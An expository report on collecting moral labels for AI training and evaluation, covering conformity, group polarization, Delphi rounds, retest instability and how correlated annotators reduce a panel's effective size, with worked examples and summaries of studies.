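# Group discussion, Delphi rounds and polarization when collecting moral labels

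## How moral labels are collected and where annotators can influence one another

A moral label is a recorded judgment that an act, a text or an AI model's answer is acceptable, harmful or wrong. Developers train AI systems on these labels to teach them what to refuse or avoid, and testers use the labels to score their behavior. Annotators, the people who supply the labels, may be members of the public paid per task by a recruitment platform, or people who know a language, region or subject that the task requires.

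Projects usually give each item to several annotators, who often disagree on moral questions. A project can leave the disagreement as it is, show annotators one another's verdicts, or have them discuss the item. Both kinds of contact change answers. It is harder to tell whether the answers improve, because many moral items have no answer key. It is therefore important to state precisely which answers changed, in which direction, and compared with what.

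### From several judgments to one label

The following invented example recurs throughout this report. Five annotators rate how acceptable an AI model's answer is, from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). Their ratings are 3, 6, 6, 7 and 8, with a mean of 6.0. The project labels an answer "acceptable" if the mean is at least 6.5, so this answer does not get the label.

The same five ratings would have made the answer acceptable under a different rule. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, describe the usual ways of combining several judgments: averaging, majority vote, and adjudication, in which an expert (often one of the researchers) settles the disputed items. If a majority vote counts any rating above the midpoint of 5 as a yes, four of the five annotators approve and the answer is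 acceptable. An adjudicator could decide either way.

Majority voting is still ordinary practice. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) had three annotators independently label 100 everyday dilemmas and took the majority answer. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when everyone agrees. Kappa was 0.92 on which option would benefit the person in the dilemma, but 0.71 on the more evaluative question of whether that person played a good, bad or neutral part.

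The alternative is to keep the label distribution, the full spread of answers to an item. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and kept all 15,000 ratings. Two examples fixed the ends of the scale, a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and a request for help with child trafficking at 100. Ratings varied most for prompts of moderate to fairly high harm. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe a growing body of work that treats such variation as information, whereas older practice treated it as noise.

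Projects also differ in how much they publish. According to Prabhakaran and colleagues, some release a single label per item, some the percentage of annotators who gave each answer, some every annotator's answers under an anonymous code, and a few add the annotators' social backgrounds. A single label can misrepresent the annotators. In one data set of emotion labels, the majority label for disgust had very low agreement with 27 of the 82 annotators. Outsiders can trace whether annotators changed their minds after contact with one another only if the project releases each person's ratings from before and after that contact.

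### Four collection protocols

In independent rating, each annotator answers alone and never learns what the others said. Both the dilemma labels and the harm ratings above came from independent rating. Shared instructions and examples may still push annotators' answers in the same direction, but the annotators cannot influence one another.

In a second protocol, annotators see their peers' verdicts before giving a rating. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this protocol in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, using 135 personal conflicts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where strangers judge who was at fault. Participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating. Some then saw what share of forum users agreed with them, and everyone answered again. That share contains no arguments, so any change it causes is a response to the verdicts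 themselves.

In free discussion, nobody controls who speaks, in what order, or what gets passed on, so an annotator hears other people's reasons and verdicts together with each speaker's confidence and standing in the group. Labelling teams hold such discussions, often while training annotators. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), pairs of annotators who knew Myanmar's politics labelled the same posts and met for peer feedback at the end of each cycle. By the fourth cycle, average agreement within pairs had risen from 68.75% to 93%.

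That figure would rise whether the annotators came to understand the definition of hate speech better or learned to anticipate each other. Percentage agreement also makes annotators look more reliable than they are when hate speech is rare. Suppose a batch of 100 posts contains one hateful post, and one annotator marks only that post as hateful while the other marks all 100 as harmless. They agree on 99% of the posts, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters after correcting for chance, is zero.

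The Delphi procedure gives annotators more contact with one another than labeling alone, but less than group discussion. Annotators rate anonymously in repeated rounds, and between rounds a facilitator sends them a summary of the panel's answers, ideally with reasons.

### Three outputs of one procedure

A project in which annotators have contact with one another can collect three kinds of label. The first private rating is the judgment each person gives alone before the contact. The group label is the single judgment the group agrees to report. The later private rating is the judgment each person gives alone after the contact. Papers and data sets do not always make clear which kind they contain.

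The difference can determine the label. Suppose the five annotators talk and agree to report a 7. Asked privately the next day, they answer 4, 6, 6, 7 and 8, a mean of 6.2. The group label is above the threshold of 6.5, but the mean private rating is below it both before and after the discussion. The annotator who started at 3 moved one point privately, to 4, and went along with the group on the other three.

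Experiments differ on whether shifts made in a group last once people answer alone. Paicheler and Bouchet (1973), in *Attitude polarization, familiarization and group process*, observed participants agreeing unwillingly under pressure in a group discussion, then moving back noticeably when they answered alone. In the same year Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, in *Group-Induced Extremization*, reviewed ten published studies, most of which required groups to reach consensus. Three of those studies collected private ratings afterwards, and the shift lasted. One of the three had found larger shifts when participants were thinking about a rival school, but that difference disappeared when they answered alone. A group label may therefore accurately reflect what the group's members privately think, but a project can find out only by asking them again separately.

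### Convergence and group polarization

Convergence means that private ratings become less spread out after annotators have contact with one another, whether or not the average changes. The usual measure of spread is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For ratings of 3, 6, 6, 7 and 8, the mean is 6 and the squared distances are 9, 0, 0, 1 and 4, so the variance is 14/5 = 2.8. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* compares the variance of group members' private ratings of moral dilemmas before and after deliberation, and reports a clear fall.

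Group polarization is measured by the group's mean rating, regardless of the spread. Let c be the midpoint of the scale, m₁ the group's mean before discussion and m₂ its mean afterwards. The group has polarized if m₂ is on the same side of the midpoint as m₁ and further from it, so that |m₂ − c| > |m₁ − c|. If the mean has moved towards the midpoint instead, the group has depolarized. In everyday speech, a polarized public is one that has split into two camps. That kind of split would increase the variance of the ratings but might not move the mean.

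Starting from 3, 6, 6, 7 and 8, with the midpoint at 5, the five annotators could end up in any of these positions:

| Later private ratings | Mean | Variance | What happened | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6.0 | 0.40 | Convergence only | Not acceptable |
| 4, 7, 7, 8, 9 | 7.0 | 2.80 | Group polarization only | Acceptable |
| 6, 6, 6, 7, 8 | 6.6 | 0.64 | Both | Acceptable |
| 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5.4 | 0.24 | Convergence with depolarization | Not acceptable |

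In the row where both occur, four annotators do not move and the lone dissenter goes from 3 to 6. That one change pushes the group's mean further from the midpoint and flips the label. Lamm and colleagues pointed out this possibility with a group of four on a scale from −5 to +5. Its members start at +5, +2, +1 and −2, with a mean of +1.5. The member at −2 moves to 0, nobody else changes, and the mean rises to +2. The group looks more extreme, although the only person who moved became more moderate. The members' average distance from the midpoint falls from 2.5 to 2.

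So it matters whose extremity a study measures. Brauer (1995) defines group polarization at the level of the individual, as the tendency of a person's attitude to become more extreme during discussion with people of similar opinion. This report uses the group's mean, as most of the early experiments did. Lamm and colleagues call this "extremization" and reserve "polarization" for a shift of the whole sample of groups towards the side that the sample favoured at the start. The two usually occur together, but a group that starts on the less popular side and moves further in that direction increases measured extremization while reducing measured polarization.

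### Ratings that change without any contact

Suppose a project records ratings of 3, 6, 6, 7 and 8 before a discussion and 6, 6, 6, 7 and 8 after it. The group may have persuaded the person who gave the 3, but that person might also have given a 6 a week later without any discussion.

People often change their moral ratings when asked again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma an agent could cause one person's death to save five others, and participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should do it. On average, 49% of ratings changed, and those that changed moved by nearly two points. In 14% of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, from leaning towards "should" to leaning towards "should not" or the reverse. If five annotators each crossed over independently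 at that rate, 53% of five-person panels would contain at least one reversal within a week, even without any discussion.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether people had changed their ratings because they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between sessions. They brought participants back for a third session, and 241 gave usable answers. People who change their minds for a reason should mostly keep their new ratings, but those whose rating had changed between the first two sessions had about three times the odds of changing it again. When asked directly, about 16% of participants said that reflection or discussion had changed their mind about at least one dilemma. These people accounted for only 17% of the rating changes between the first two sessions and 19% of the larger revisions. The researchers acknowledge that self-reports are weak evidence, because people often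 misjudge why they changed an answer. Some of the instability may also be measurement error, if people's views are steady but a seven-point scale captures them badly. Whether the views or the measurements are unstable hardly matters to a labelling project at this stage, since both produce changes in labels that discussion did not cause.

These dilemmas are hard by design, and people answer easy cases much more consistently. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get a donated kidney, and included the same pairs in as many as ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals in the larger of the paper's two studies departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time or less. On controversial pairs, they did so roughly 10 to 18% of the time.

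A project that sends only its disputed items to discussion can overestimate how much the discussion reduced disagreement. Some of the disagreement on those items is real, and some arises because annotators happened to answer unusually high or low that day. On a second rating, these chance differences tend to even out and the spread shrinks. The project would then see convergence even if its annotators had not discussed the items between ratings.

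However, some of the change in annotators' answers without contact with one another is not noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney task with 404 people over three to five sessions and found that answers to repeated pairs varied 6 to 20% of the time. Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. This could be fatigue or people working out what they actually care about, and the choices alone do not show which. The instability also affects AI systems trained on the answers. In one test, each model was fitted to one person's choices and then used to predict that person's other choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable.

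The remedy is a control group of annotators who rate the same items twice, over the same interval, without contact. Chance should decide who talks and who does not. The effect of contact is then a difference between two changes:

effect = (change with contact) − (change without contact)

If the average rating rises from 6.0 to 6.6 in panels that discuss and from 6.0 to 6.2 among annotators who work alone, discussion accounts for 0.4 of the panels' 0.6-point rise. To measure convergence, the researchers also have to sort the solitary annotators into sets of five, only for the analysis, and compute the variance of each set, because one person's rating has no spread.

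Chen and colleagues included such a group. Between their two answers, its members picked a topic for the dilemma and saw nothing about other people's views. Within one short survey, 5.3% of their answers weakened, meaning that they switched verdict or lost confidence, and 8.6% of the answers with room to rise gained confidence. Among participants who saw how the forum had divided, 15.9% of answers weakened, so the display accounts for about 10.6 percentage points. Without the control group, the display would have appeared to account for all 15.9 points.

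Averages are often steadier than individual judgments because one person's rise cancels another's fall. The review by Lamm and colleagues reports no shift from repetition alone in the early experiments that included a retest without discussion, and Paicheler and Bouchet likewise saw no polarization when people worked through the material alone. This suggests that repetition did not cause the group polarization in those studies, but it is weaker evidence that repetition did not cause convergence or change any one annotator's mind.

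Average answers can also shift before any discussion. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* follows the same participants through a quick intuitive answer, a period of thinking alone and a group discussion. The share of utilitarian answers, which favour the best overall outcome even if it means harming someone, fell from 52.9% at first to 43.7% after thinking alone and 37.0% after discussion. Since 9.2 points of the 15.9-point drop came before anyone had spoken, comparing only the first and last figures would not isolate the effect of discussion. The remaining 6.7 points could also be partly due to extra time with the problem. To test this, a control group would need to think alone for as long as the others talk, rather than just answer twice.

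## Conforming to visible verdicts and to confident peers

Suppose an annotator learns that her four colleagues rated an answer 6, 6, 7 and 8, but not why. She has learned nothing new about the answer itself. People in her position often change their ratings anyway, and experiments since the 1950s have measured how often.

### Fitting in and learning from others

The annotator could change her score for two different reasons. Alshaalan (2022), in a doctoral thesis on moral conformity in Britain and Kuwait, takes the distinction from a 1955 paper by the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard. Normative influence is "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another". Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". The influence is normative if she privately thinks the answer deserves a 3 but says 6 to avoid looking difficult.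 It is informational if she says 6 because four careful people saw no harm and she suspects she misread something.

Only informational influence gives a rater a reason to keep her new rating once she is alone, so a later private rating helps to distinguish it from normative influence. The test is imperfect because a rater who gave way to avoid friction may stick to her public answer to avoid contradicting herself, and one who learned from her colleagues may return to her original rating after a week.

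On a moral item, it is also unclear what her colleagues' verdicts are evidence of. They might be evidence that she missed a qualification in the answer or that the project's guidelines set a looser standard than hers, and she could check either of those. They might also be evidence that the answer is acceptable, but only if her colleagues are good judges of such things, and there is no answer key to test them against.

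### Asch's lines

Solomon Asch studied conformity using a task with an obvious right answer. A participant sat with six to eight other people, and each said aloud which of three lines matched a reference line in length. The others were confederates of the experimenter, and nearly all of them answered before the participant did. In 12 of the 18 rounds, they all named the same wrong line. People who did the task alone were right 99% of the time, according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan. In the groups, Asch's 123 participants erred on 36.8% of the rounds in which the confederates were wrong (Franzen and Mader, 2023, *The power of social influence*). About three quarters of the participants gave in at least once.

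The result has held up well. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 125 experiments of this type with an average effect size of 0.89, which psychologists would call large. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 participants and five confederates per group, and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid participants for correct answers.

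If people conform only to avoid awkwardness, paying them for correct answers should make them conform less, and in Bern it did to some extent. But Franzen and Mader also describe an older experiment by Baron and colleagues, in which participants had to identify people they had seen. Payment cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. The increase makes sense if people who are unsure treat the group as evidence, because the more they want to be right, the more they rely on it. The experiment had only 90 participants across four conditions, and other studies of payment have had conflicting results. Still, a disputed moral item is more like the hard task than like Asch's lines, so a project should not count on better pay or instructions to be careful to keep ratings independent, and a bonus for matching the majority would directly reward conformity.

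Franzen and Mader also asked their participants five political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power in Switzerland, and report a conformity rate of 38%. Someone who agrees with the group on a matter of opinion may already have held that view, so it helps to compare their answers with those of people who answer alone. An early experiment by Crutchfield, which Franzen and Mader recount, made that comparison. Of the 40 people who answered alone, 19% agreed that a society may suspend free speech whenever it feels threatened, compared with 58% of the 50 people who first saw others agree. These participants answered anonymously, so anonymity, one of the protections in a Delphi procedure, does not by itself stop visible verdicts from changing answers.

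### Moral questions in Asch's design

Kundu and Cummins applied the design to moral dilemmas in 2013. Participants rated aloud how permissible the action was in each of 12 dilemmas, either alone or in a group with three confederates, who rated the actions the opposite of how most people do. According to Alshaalan, participants followed the confederates toward both harsher and more permissive ratings, and also followed the group on two further dilemmas that normally divide people. Capuano and Chekroun describe the effect as strong. However, the experiment had only 33 participants, so it suggests that people conform on moral questions but can't reliably show by how much.

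A second experiment, reported in *Conformorality. A Study on Group Conditioning of Normative Judgment* (Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova, 2012), had 97 participants and a better comparison. Participants rated scenarios in which someone broke a moral rule, a social convention or a norm of decency, first alone and online, then again about two weeks later. Some gave their second ratings face to face with three confederates, whose answers were two scale points more extreme than usual. Others sat at computers in the same room as the confederates but could not see them, and a control group rated the scenarios alone again.

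Participants who met face to face conformed on all three kinds of scenario, though less on moral rules than on conventions and decency. Alshaalan reports that participants at computers conformed more than the control group on moral and conventional scenarios, but less on decency. If the face-to-face result carries over to labelling, annotators who hear one another would conform more on labels such as "crude" or "inappropriate" than on labels such as "harmful", though many safety guidelines put all of these under one heading.

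Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, report a higher rate of change. They asked 103 people to judge privately, from short descriptions of behavior, whether someone was a good or a bad person. Within two weeks, each participant judged the same 20 cases in front of three peers, who always gave the opposite of the participant's earlier answer. Participants reversed themselves 43% of the time. The study compared people only with their own earlier answers, so the 43% includes judgments that would have changed without peers. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, which gives a rough idea of how many, although those dilemmas were harder than most judgments of character.

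In a second experiment, with 138 people in virtual reality, the rate was 28%. Whether participants believed that humans or an AI controlled the other figures made no clear difference. Showing annotators a model's suggested label before they answer may therefore influence them much as a colleague's verdict would.

People with strong moral convictions conform less. Alshaalan describes two experiments by Hornsey and colleagues, on gay rights and on a government apology to Aboriginal Australians. Participants with weak moral attitudes became more willing to act privately in line with what they believed others thought, but those with strong attitudes did not. Capuano and Chekroun summarize an online discussion of torture among 170 students, in which moral conviction predicted resistance to the majority both in public and in private. Once panel members know each other's views, the panel's ratings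 may therefore over-represent the view of its most committed members, because the less committed are more likely to adjust.

Conformity may also depend on which view the majority holds. In two studies, *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect* tested people on trolley dilemmas, in which causing one death would prevent several, and gave some of them invented figures on how others had answered. Participants conformed strongly when the supposed majority refused to cause the death, and hardly at all when it favoured causing it. One explanation is that people are reluctant to appear willing to sacrifice someone. Whether the asymmetry runs this way in every population is far from settled, but if it does, showing people others' verdicts would push labels towards prohibition on average, even when equal numbers of the displayed majorities favour each side.

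### Seeing how a crowd divided

Confederates and invented figures can make a majority look more united than real annotators would be. Chen and colleagues used real disagreement, drawn from 54,827 verdicts by forum users on 135 everyday conflicts from Reddit. For each conflict, they calculated the split, meaning the share of users on each side, and the certainty, meaning the share of comments on each side that sounded certain. They used a language model to classify how certain the writer sounded in the comment that came with each verdict.

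The 2,159 participants each judged two conflicts, saw a display, and judged again, which produced 4,318 pairs of judgments. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see the split, the certainty of each side, both or neither. They counted a judgment as weakened if the participant switched verdicts or lost confidence, and as strengthened if the participant kept the same verdict with more confidence. Only the 1,924 judgments that began below full confidence could strengthen.

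| What participants saw | Weakened | Strengthened, where possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's views | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty on each side | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Split of opinion | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

After people saw the split, 27.3% of minority judgments weakened, compared with 7.9% of majority judgments. People in the majority were also more likely to become more confident. A labelling tool that shows a running tally of votes could therefore reduce dissent and strengthen the majority view without anyone offering a reason. The overall rates partly reflect the choice of conflicts, since in 105 of the 135 at least 30% of forum users had taken the less popular side. In a batch of easy items, fewer annotators would be in the minority, but those who were would face a larger majority, and judgments weakened more often when a larger share of people disagreed.

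When participants saw how certain other users were but not how the verdicts split, certainty on both sides affected whether their judgments weakened. If the users who shared a participant's verdict were at least as certain as their opponents, 5.3% of judgments weakened, the same as in the control group, compared with 18.5% if the opponents were more certain. The paper's regression coefficients imply that a ten-point rise in the share of certain comments on the participant's own side went with 22% lower odds of weakening, and the same rise on the opposing side with 23% higher odds.

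This balance disappeared when participants also saw the split. Ten more points of certainty among like-minded users still went with 15% lower odds of weakening, but ten more points among opponents went with only 5% higher odds, an effect small enough to be chance. People who can see the split still seem to take reassurance from confident allies but pay less attention to confident opponents. But the margin of error on the opponents' figure runs from 5% lower odds to 16% higher, so their certainty could matter about as much as that of allies.

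Chen and colleagues also did not assign levels of certainty at random. The side that sounded surer on Reddit may have had the better case, and participants on the other side might have wavered for that reason. The study's random assignment shows that the displays changed judgments, but not which feature of a display was responsible, so Chen and colleagues describe the links with certainty as associations.

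Fear of disapproval probably played only a small part, because participants answered a survey and no forum user would see their answers. Some may have felt that the researchers expected them to react to the figures. Others treated the figures as information. One wrote that a crowd "split almost 50/50 leaves me a little uncertain". Participants who saw only the split mentioned it in 32% of their explanations for their second answers. But explaining was optional, and Chen and colleagues could not use the replies to separate conformity from selective attention or other causes.

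The experiment also cannot show whether the second judgments were better than the first. "Weakened" describes a change from the person's own starting point, and these conflicts have no answer key to show whether the change was towards the truth. A large, confident majority may have seen something the participant missed, or its members may all share the same mistake. Reassurance from allies is just as ambiguous, since it helps a minority resist changing its judgment whether or not that judgment is sound.

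### Confident colleagues and first speakers

In a live panel, an annotator also hears how sure each colleague sounds. The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign that the speaker knows. This habit is sensible where confident people are usually right, but *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) cites research that finds only a weak connection between confidence and accuracy. It also cites evidence that less confident people are more willing to seek advice and change their minds. A confident member can therefore influence a group's average both by drawing others toward their answer and by keeping that answer while others change theirs.

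Gürçay and colleagues propose a model of the second effect. Let n be the size of the group and c the number of members whom a person expects to do worse than themselves. Then:

second estimate = (c/n) × first estimate + ((n − c)/n) × group median

The model was built for factual estimates, but the five annotators from the earlier example can show how it works. Their ratings were 3, 6, 6, 7 and 8, with a median of 6. Suppose the annotator at 8 expects to do better than all four colleagues, the one at 7 better than two, and the one at 3 better than only one. The 8 becomes 7.6, the 7 becomes 6.4, the 3 becomes 5.4, and the two 6s don't change. The mean rises from 6.0 to 6.28 without anyone giving a reason for a rating. If the annotators at 3 and 8 swapped levels of confidence, the mean would instead fall to 5.68, again without anyone giving a reason.

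Other experiments test what happens when partners weigh each other's confidence. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes pairs who looked for a faint visual signal and then agreed on an answer. Working together helped when the partners were about equally good at the task. When the experimenters added noise to one partner's signal, the pair did worse than its better member, even if the same person had the noisy signal every time. Pairs avoided this loss when they reported confidence through a non-verbal system the experimenters supplied, but well-matched partners gained less from it than from free conversation. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* likewise reports that joint decisions suffer badly when partners have evidence of unequal quality.

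Part of the trouble is equality bias, the tendency to give people's judgments too similar a weight when their abilities differ. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that treating everyone as equally able may help a group avoid conflict or share responsibility for a hard decision. Members of small groups also come to match one another's expressed confidence, which further hides differences in ability. Equality bias may therefore coexist with the confidence heuristic because people use confidence to judge who knows best when everyone has come to sound about equally sure.

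Whether annotators should be weighted equally depends on what the label is for. If a post uses political slang from Myanmar, annotators who know the slang should have more say in what the post means. But if the label should record how acceptable a population finds the post, everyone's opinion should count equally, because giving supposedly better judges more weight would distort the result.

Speaking order also matters because of anchoring, the tendency of later answers to stay close to the first one. Suppose each of the five annotators announces a rating halfway between her private rating and the average of what she has heard so far. If the annotator whose private rating is 3 speaks first and the one whose rating is 8 speaks last, the panel announces 3, 4.5, 4.9, 5.6 and 6.2, with a mean of 4.8. If those two swap places, the panel announces 8, 7, 6.8, 7.1 and 5.1, with a mean of 6.8. The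 private ratings average 6.0 both times, but the announced mean passes the threshold of 6.5 only in the second order. Under this rule the first speaker's rating makes up 49% of the announced mean and the last speaker's private rating 10%, compared with 20% each under equal weighting. Real people may be influenced more or less than this by what they hear, but any steady pull towards earlier answers gives the first speaker an advantage.

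That advantage is more worrying if the people who speak first differ from the rest. In *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not*, Linn, Lawley and colleagues (2024) analyze a mathematical model of large groups whose members gather evidence independently until they are ready to decide. The first to decide are those with the strongest initial bias, and they follow it whatever the truth is. The last to decide behave as if they had started without a bias. The model doesn't include conversation, and it describes groups much larger than five. But if a moderator opens by asking who already has a view, the volunteers may well be the people whom the item has influenced least. Calling on annotators in random order would make speaking order independent of initial bias, though whoever went first would still have an advantage.

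Where a right answer does exist, dependence between speakers also weakens the usual case for majority voting. By the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, if members judge independently and each is right more than half the time. With five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If the other four copy the first, the majority is right only 60% of the time. *Agents seeking long-term access to the wisdom of the crowd* points out that people who choose one after another already violate the theorem's independence assumption, and that a preference for staying with the group lowers the majority's accuracy further.

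### What confidence can show without an answer key

On factual questions, researchers can test whether confidence deserves any weight by collecting the answers that people gave with 80% confidence and counting how many were right. If about 80% were, those people are well calibrated. Researchers can't run this test on moral verdicts without first assuming which verdicts are correct, so they can't tell whether a confident annotator is a better moral judge than her colleagues, a worse one, or just speaks confidently.

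Her confidence may still indicate that the item struck her as clear, that she knows relevant facts, or that she has applied a firm principle. It can also predict whether she will keep her judgment. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the odds that a judgment would weaken were 46% lower for people who began with the highest confidence than for those who began with the lowest. A project can measure this stability by asking again, but a stable judgment can still be wrong. Confident people don't always hold extreme views, and in some three-person debates confident moderates helped the group to agree.

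A project can separate some of these meanings by asking narrower questions. If it asks "How sure are you that this word is a slur in this dialect?", it can check whether the word is a slur and give more weight to annotators who do well on such questions. It has no such check for "How sure are you that the reply is wrong?", so an annotator's confidence there is worth recording as part of her opinion, but there is little basis for using it to weight that opinion.

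### How copying shrinks a panel

When annotators influence one another, five ratings contain less information than five independent ones. To see how much less, write the rating of annotator i as xᵢ = μ + dᵢ. Here μ is the value that the label is supposed to estimate, and dᵢ is that annotator's deviation from it. Assume that the deviations average zero, that they all have variance σ², and that the correlation between any two of them is r. The variance of the panel's mean is then

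Var(mean) = (1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The first term in the square brackets comes from the n annotators taken singly, and the second from the n(n − 1) ways to pair one with another. The mean of m independent annotators has variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the number of independent annotators that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For five annotators with r = 0.3, m is 5/2.2, or about 2.3. Adding people to the same conversation does surprisingly little to help:

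| Correlation r | Worth of 5 annotators | Worth of 100 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

However large the group, it is equivalent to at most 1/r independent annotators. If r = 0.3, one connected group of a hundred people is equivalent to 3.3 independent annotators, while the same people split into twenty panels of five, with r = 0.3 inside each panel and no contact between panels, are equivalent to about 45.

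The loss cannot be detected from one panel's ratings, because the members' shared deviation looks exactly like a different value of μ. Annotators who move together also end up close to one another, so a project that calculates its margin of error from the spread within a panel will overestimate the label's precision. With r = 0.3 and five annotators, the usual formula gives a margin of error that is too small by a factor of about 1.8. To estimate r, a project has to give the same item to several panels and see how far their averages differ.

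A deviation is often not an error. Suppose the label should record how acceptable adults in a country find an answer. Then μ is the average rating they would all give if asked separately, and an annotator's deviation is the difference between her sincere opinion and that average. She has made no mistake if she rates the answer 3 when the national average is 6. A positive r means that members of a panel tend to fall on the same side of the average, perhaps because they listened to the same confident colleague. It can also arise without any contact between them, if a project recruits each panel from a single town or political party. If the label should instead capture what is right, deviations are moral errors and the algebra is the same, but nobody can observe μ or check that the errors average zero.

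The formula covers only differences between panels. If every annotator sees the same tally from the same forum, all the panels may shift in the same direction, and collecting more panels will not cancel the shift. Only a comparison with annotators who saw no tally would reveal it.

Letting people confer can improve their estimates when they have useful information to share, even though it makes them less independent. Gürçay and colleagues gave students 16 factual questions and let groups of eight to ten chat online for 90 seconds about each. Second estimates were more accurate than first ones on 75% of the questions, while students who worked alone did not improve significantly on any. But these students could exchange reasons as well as numbers, and the questions had correct answers. *The functional aspects of selective exposure for collective decision-making under social influence* reports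 simulations in which agents repeatedly averaged one another's opinions. Individuals improved but collective decisions got worse, because the whole group ended up acting like one moderately competent person.

Seeing only other people's verdicts on a moral item gives annotators much less to learn from than those chats did, and there is no answer key to measure any improvement against. Saving each annotator's rating before she sees anyone else's at least preserves an independent sample, however useful the later ratings turn out to be.

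## When argument brings annotators to agreement

When annotators discuss an answer, someone who rated it 3 learns why her colleagues rated it higher. Their reasons might change her mind even if their ratings alone would not. But she also hears their ratings and how sure they sound, so a panel that reaches agreement may have conformed just as people do when they see only each other's ratings.

### What a conversation can settle

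Suppose the five annotators are rating an AI model's reply to a woman whose father has dementia and keeps driving. The model suggests disabling his car without telling him. A colleague might point out a sentence the dissenter skimmed over, advising the woman to talk to her father's doctor first. Another might remind the dissenter that, under the guidelines, she should rate whether the reply would cause harm, when she had been rating whether she would do the same thing herself. She may have assumed that disabling a relative's car is always illegal, and a colleague who knows the law could correct her. Or someone might raise a moral reason she had not considered, such as the danger to pedestrians who never agreed to the risk.

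A third party could check whether she missed a sentence, misread the guidelines or got the law wrong, but nobody can check in the same way whether the danger to pedestrians outweighs the wrong of deceiving the father.

Clarifying the category can take up much of a discussion. In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), annotators labelled conversations for six attributes, including moral outrage and respect, and debated the definitions between rounds of labelling. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) describes small groups that judged public spaces, and discussion led some people to reinterpret the criteria or focus on different visual cues. If a panel has changed what it means by "respect", its ratings before and after the discussion measure different things, and the difference between them is not a change of moral view.

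Panels can also agree without anyone changing her mind. The five panelists might compromise on a rating of 5 because it lies between the lowest and highest ratings, or the dissenter might give up and say 6 after twenty minutes of discussion. A later private rating may show whether this happened, and so may the next similar item. If the point about pedestrians convinced her, she should apply it to a reply about a father with failing eyesight, but if she only compromised, she would have no new reason to apply.

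### Crowdworkers who could call a case irresolvable

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied which disagreements annotators can resolve through discussion. They recruited 316 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and used two tasks of 40 texts each. In the sarcasm task, workers decided whether a product review was sarcastic. All the reviews had split earlier annotators three to two. In the relation task, workers were given written definitions and decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Twenty-five of the sentences had a known correct answer.

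The experiment had four stages, which started an hour apart:

- In stage A, each worker classified ten texts alone, gave a confidence level, highlighted the evidence, and predicted whether other people would disagree and why. The software then formed groups of three with exactly one dissenter.
- In stage B, the group met in a text chat under invented names such as "Joyful Joliot". Everyone had to post at least one comment explaining her label.
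- In stage C, everyone read the comments and posted at least one more. Each worker then privately chose a final answer, which could be either of the two labels or "irresolvable".
- In stage D, the workers saw one another's final answers and wrote about why the disagreement had or had not ended.

Private final answers and the "irresolvable" option both make it easier to keep disagreeing, but the payment scheme encouraged agreement. Workers could earn an extra $0.50 for each disputed case on which the whole group chose the correct answer, so a lone dissenter who expected the other two to keep their answers could earn the bonus only by joining them. Few cases had an expert answer, and the researchers eventually paid the bonus to every group that agreed on one of the two labels.

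Some workers dropped out between stages, so Schaekermann and colleagues excluded 110 of their 418 groups, either because too few members remained or because the dissenter had left. The results therefore omit dissenters who gave up by quitting the task. Of the remaining 308 groups, 206 had two workers against one, and 102 had one against one because a member of the majority had left.

The researchers counted a case as resolved only if everyone in the group ended on the same one of the two original labels. They then modelled what went with resolution, and the coefficients imply these differences in odds:

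| Feature of the group or case | Odds of resolution |
|---|---|
| All members, compared with none, blamed the subjectivity of the case | 88% lower |
| All members, compared with none, blamed a fuzzy definition | 77% lower |
| All members, compared with none, blamed contradictory evidence | 77% lower |
| Members wrote equal amounts, compared with one member writing almost nothing | 77% lower |
| Two against one, compared with one against one | 49% lower |

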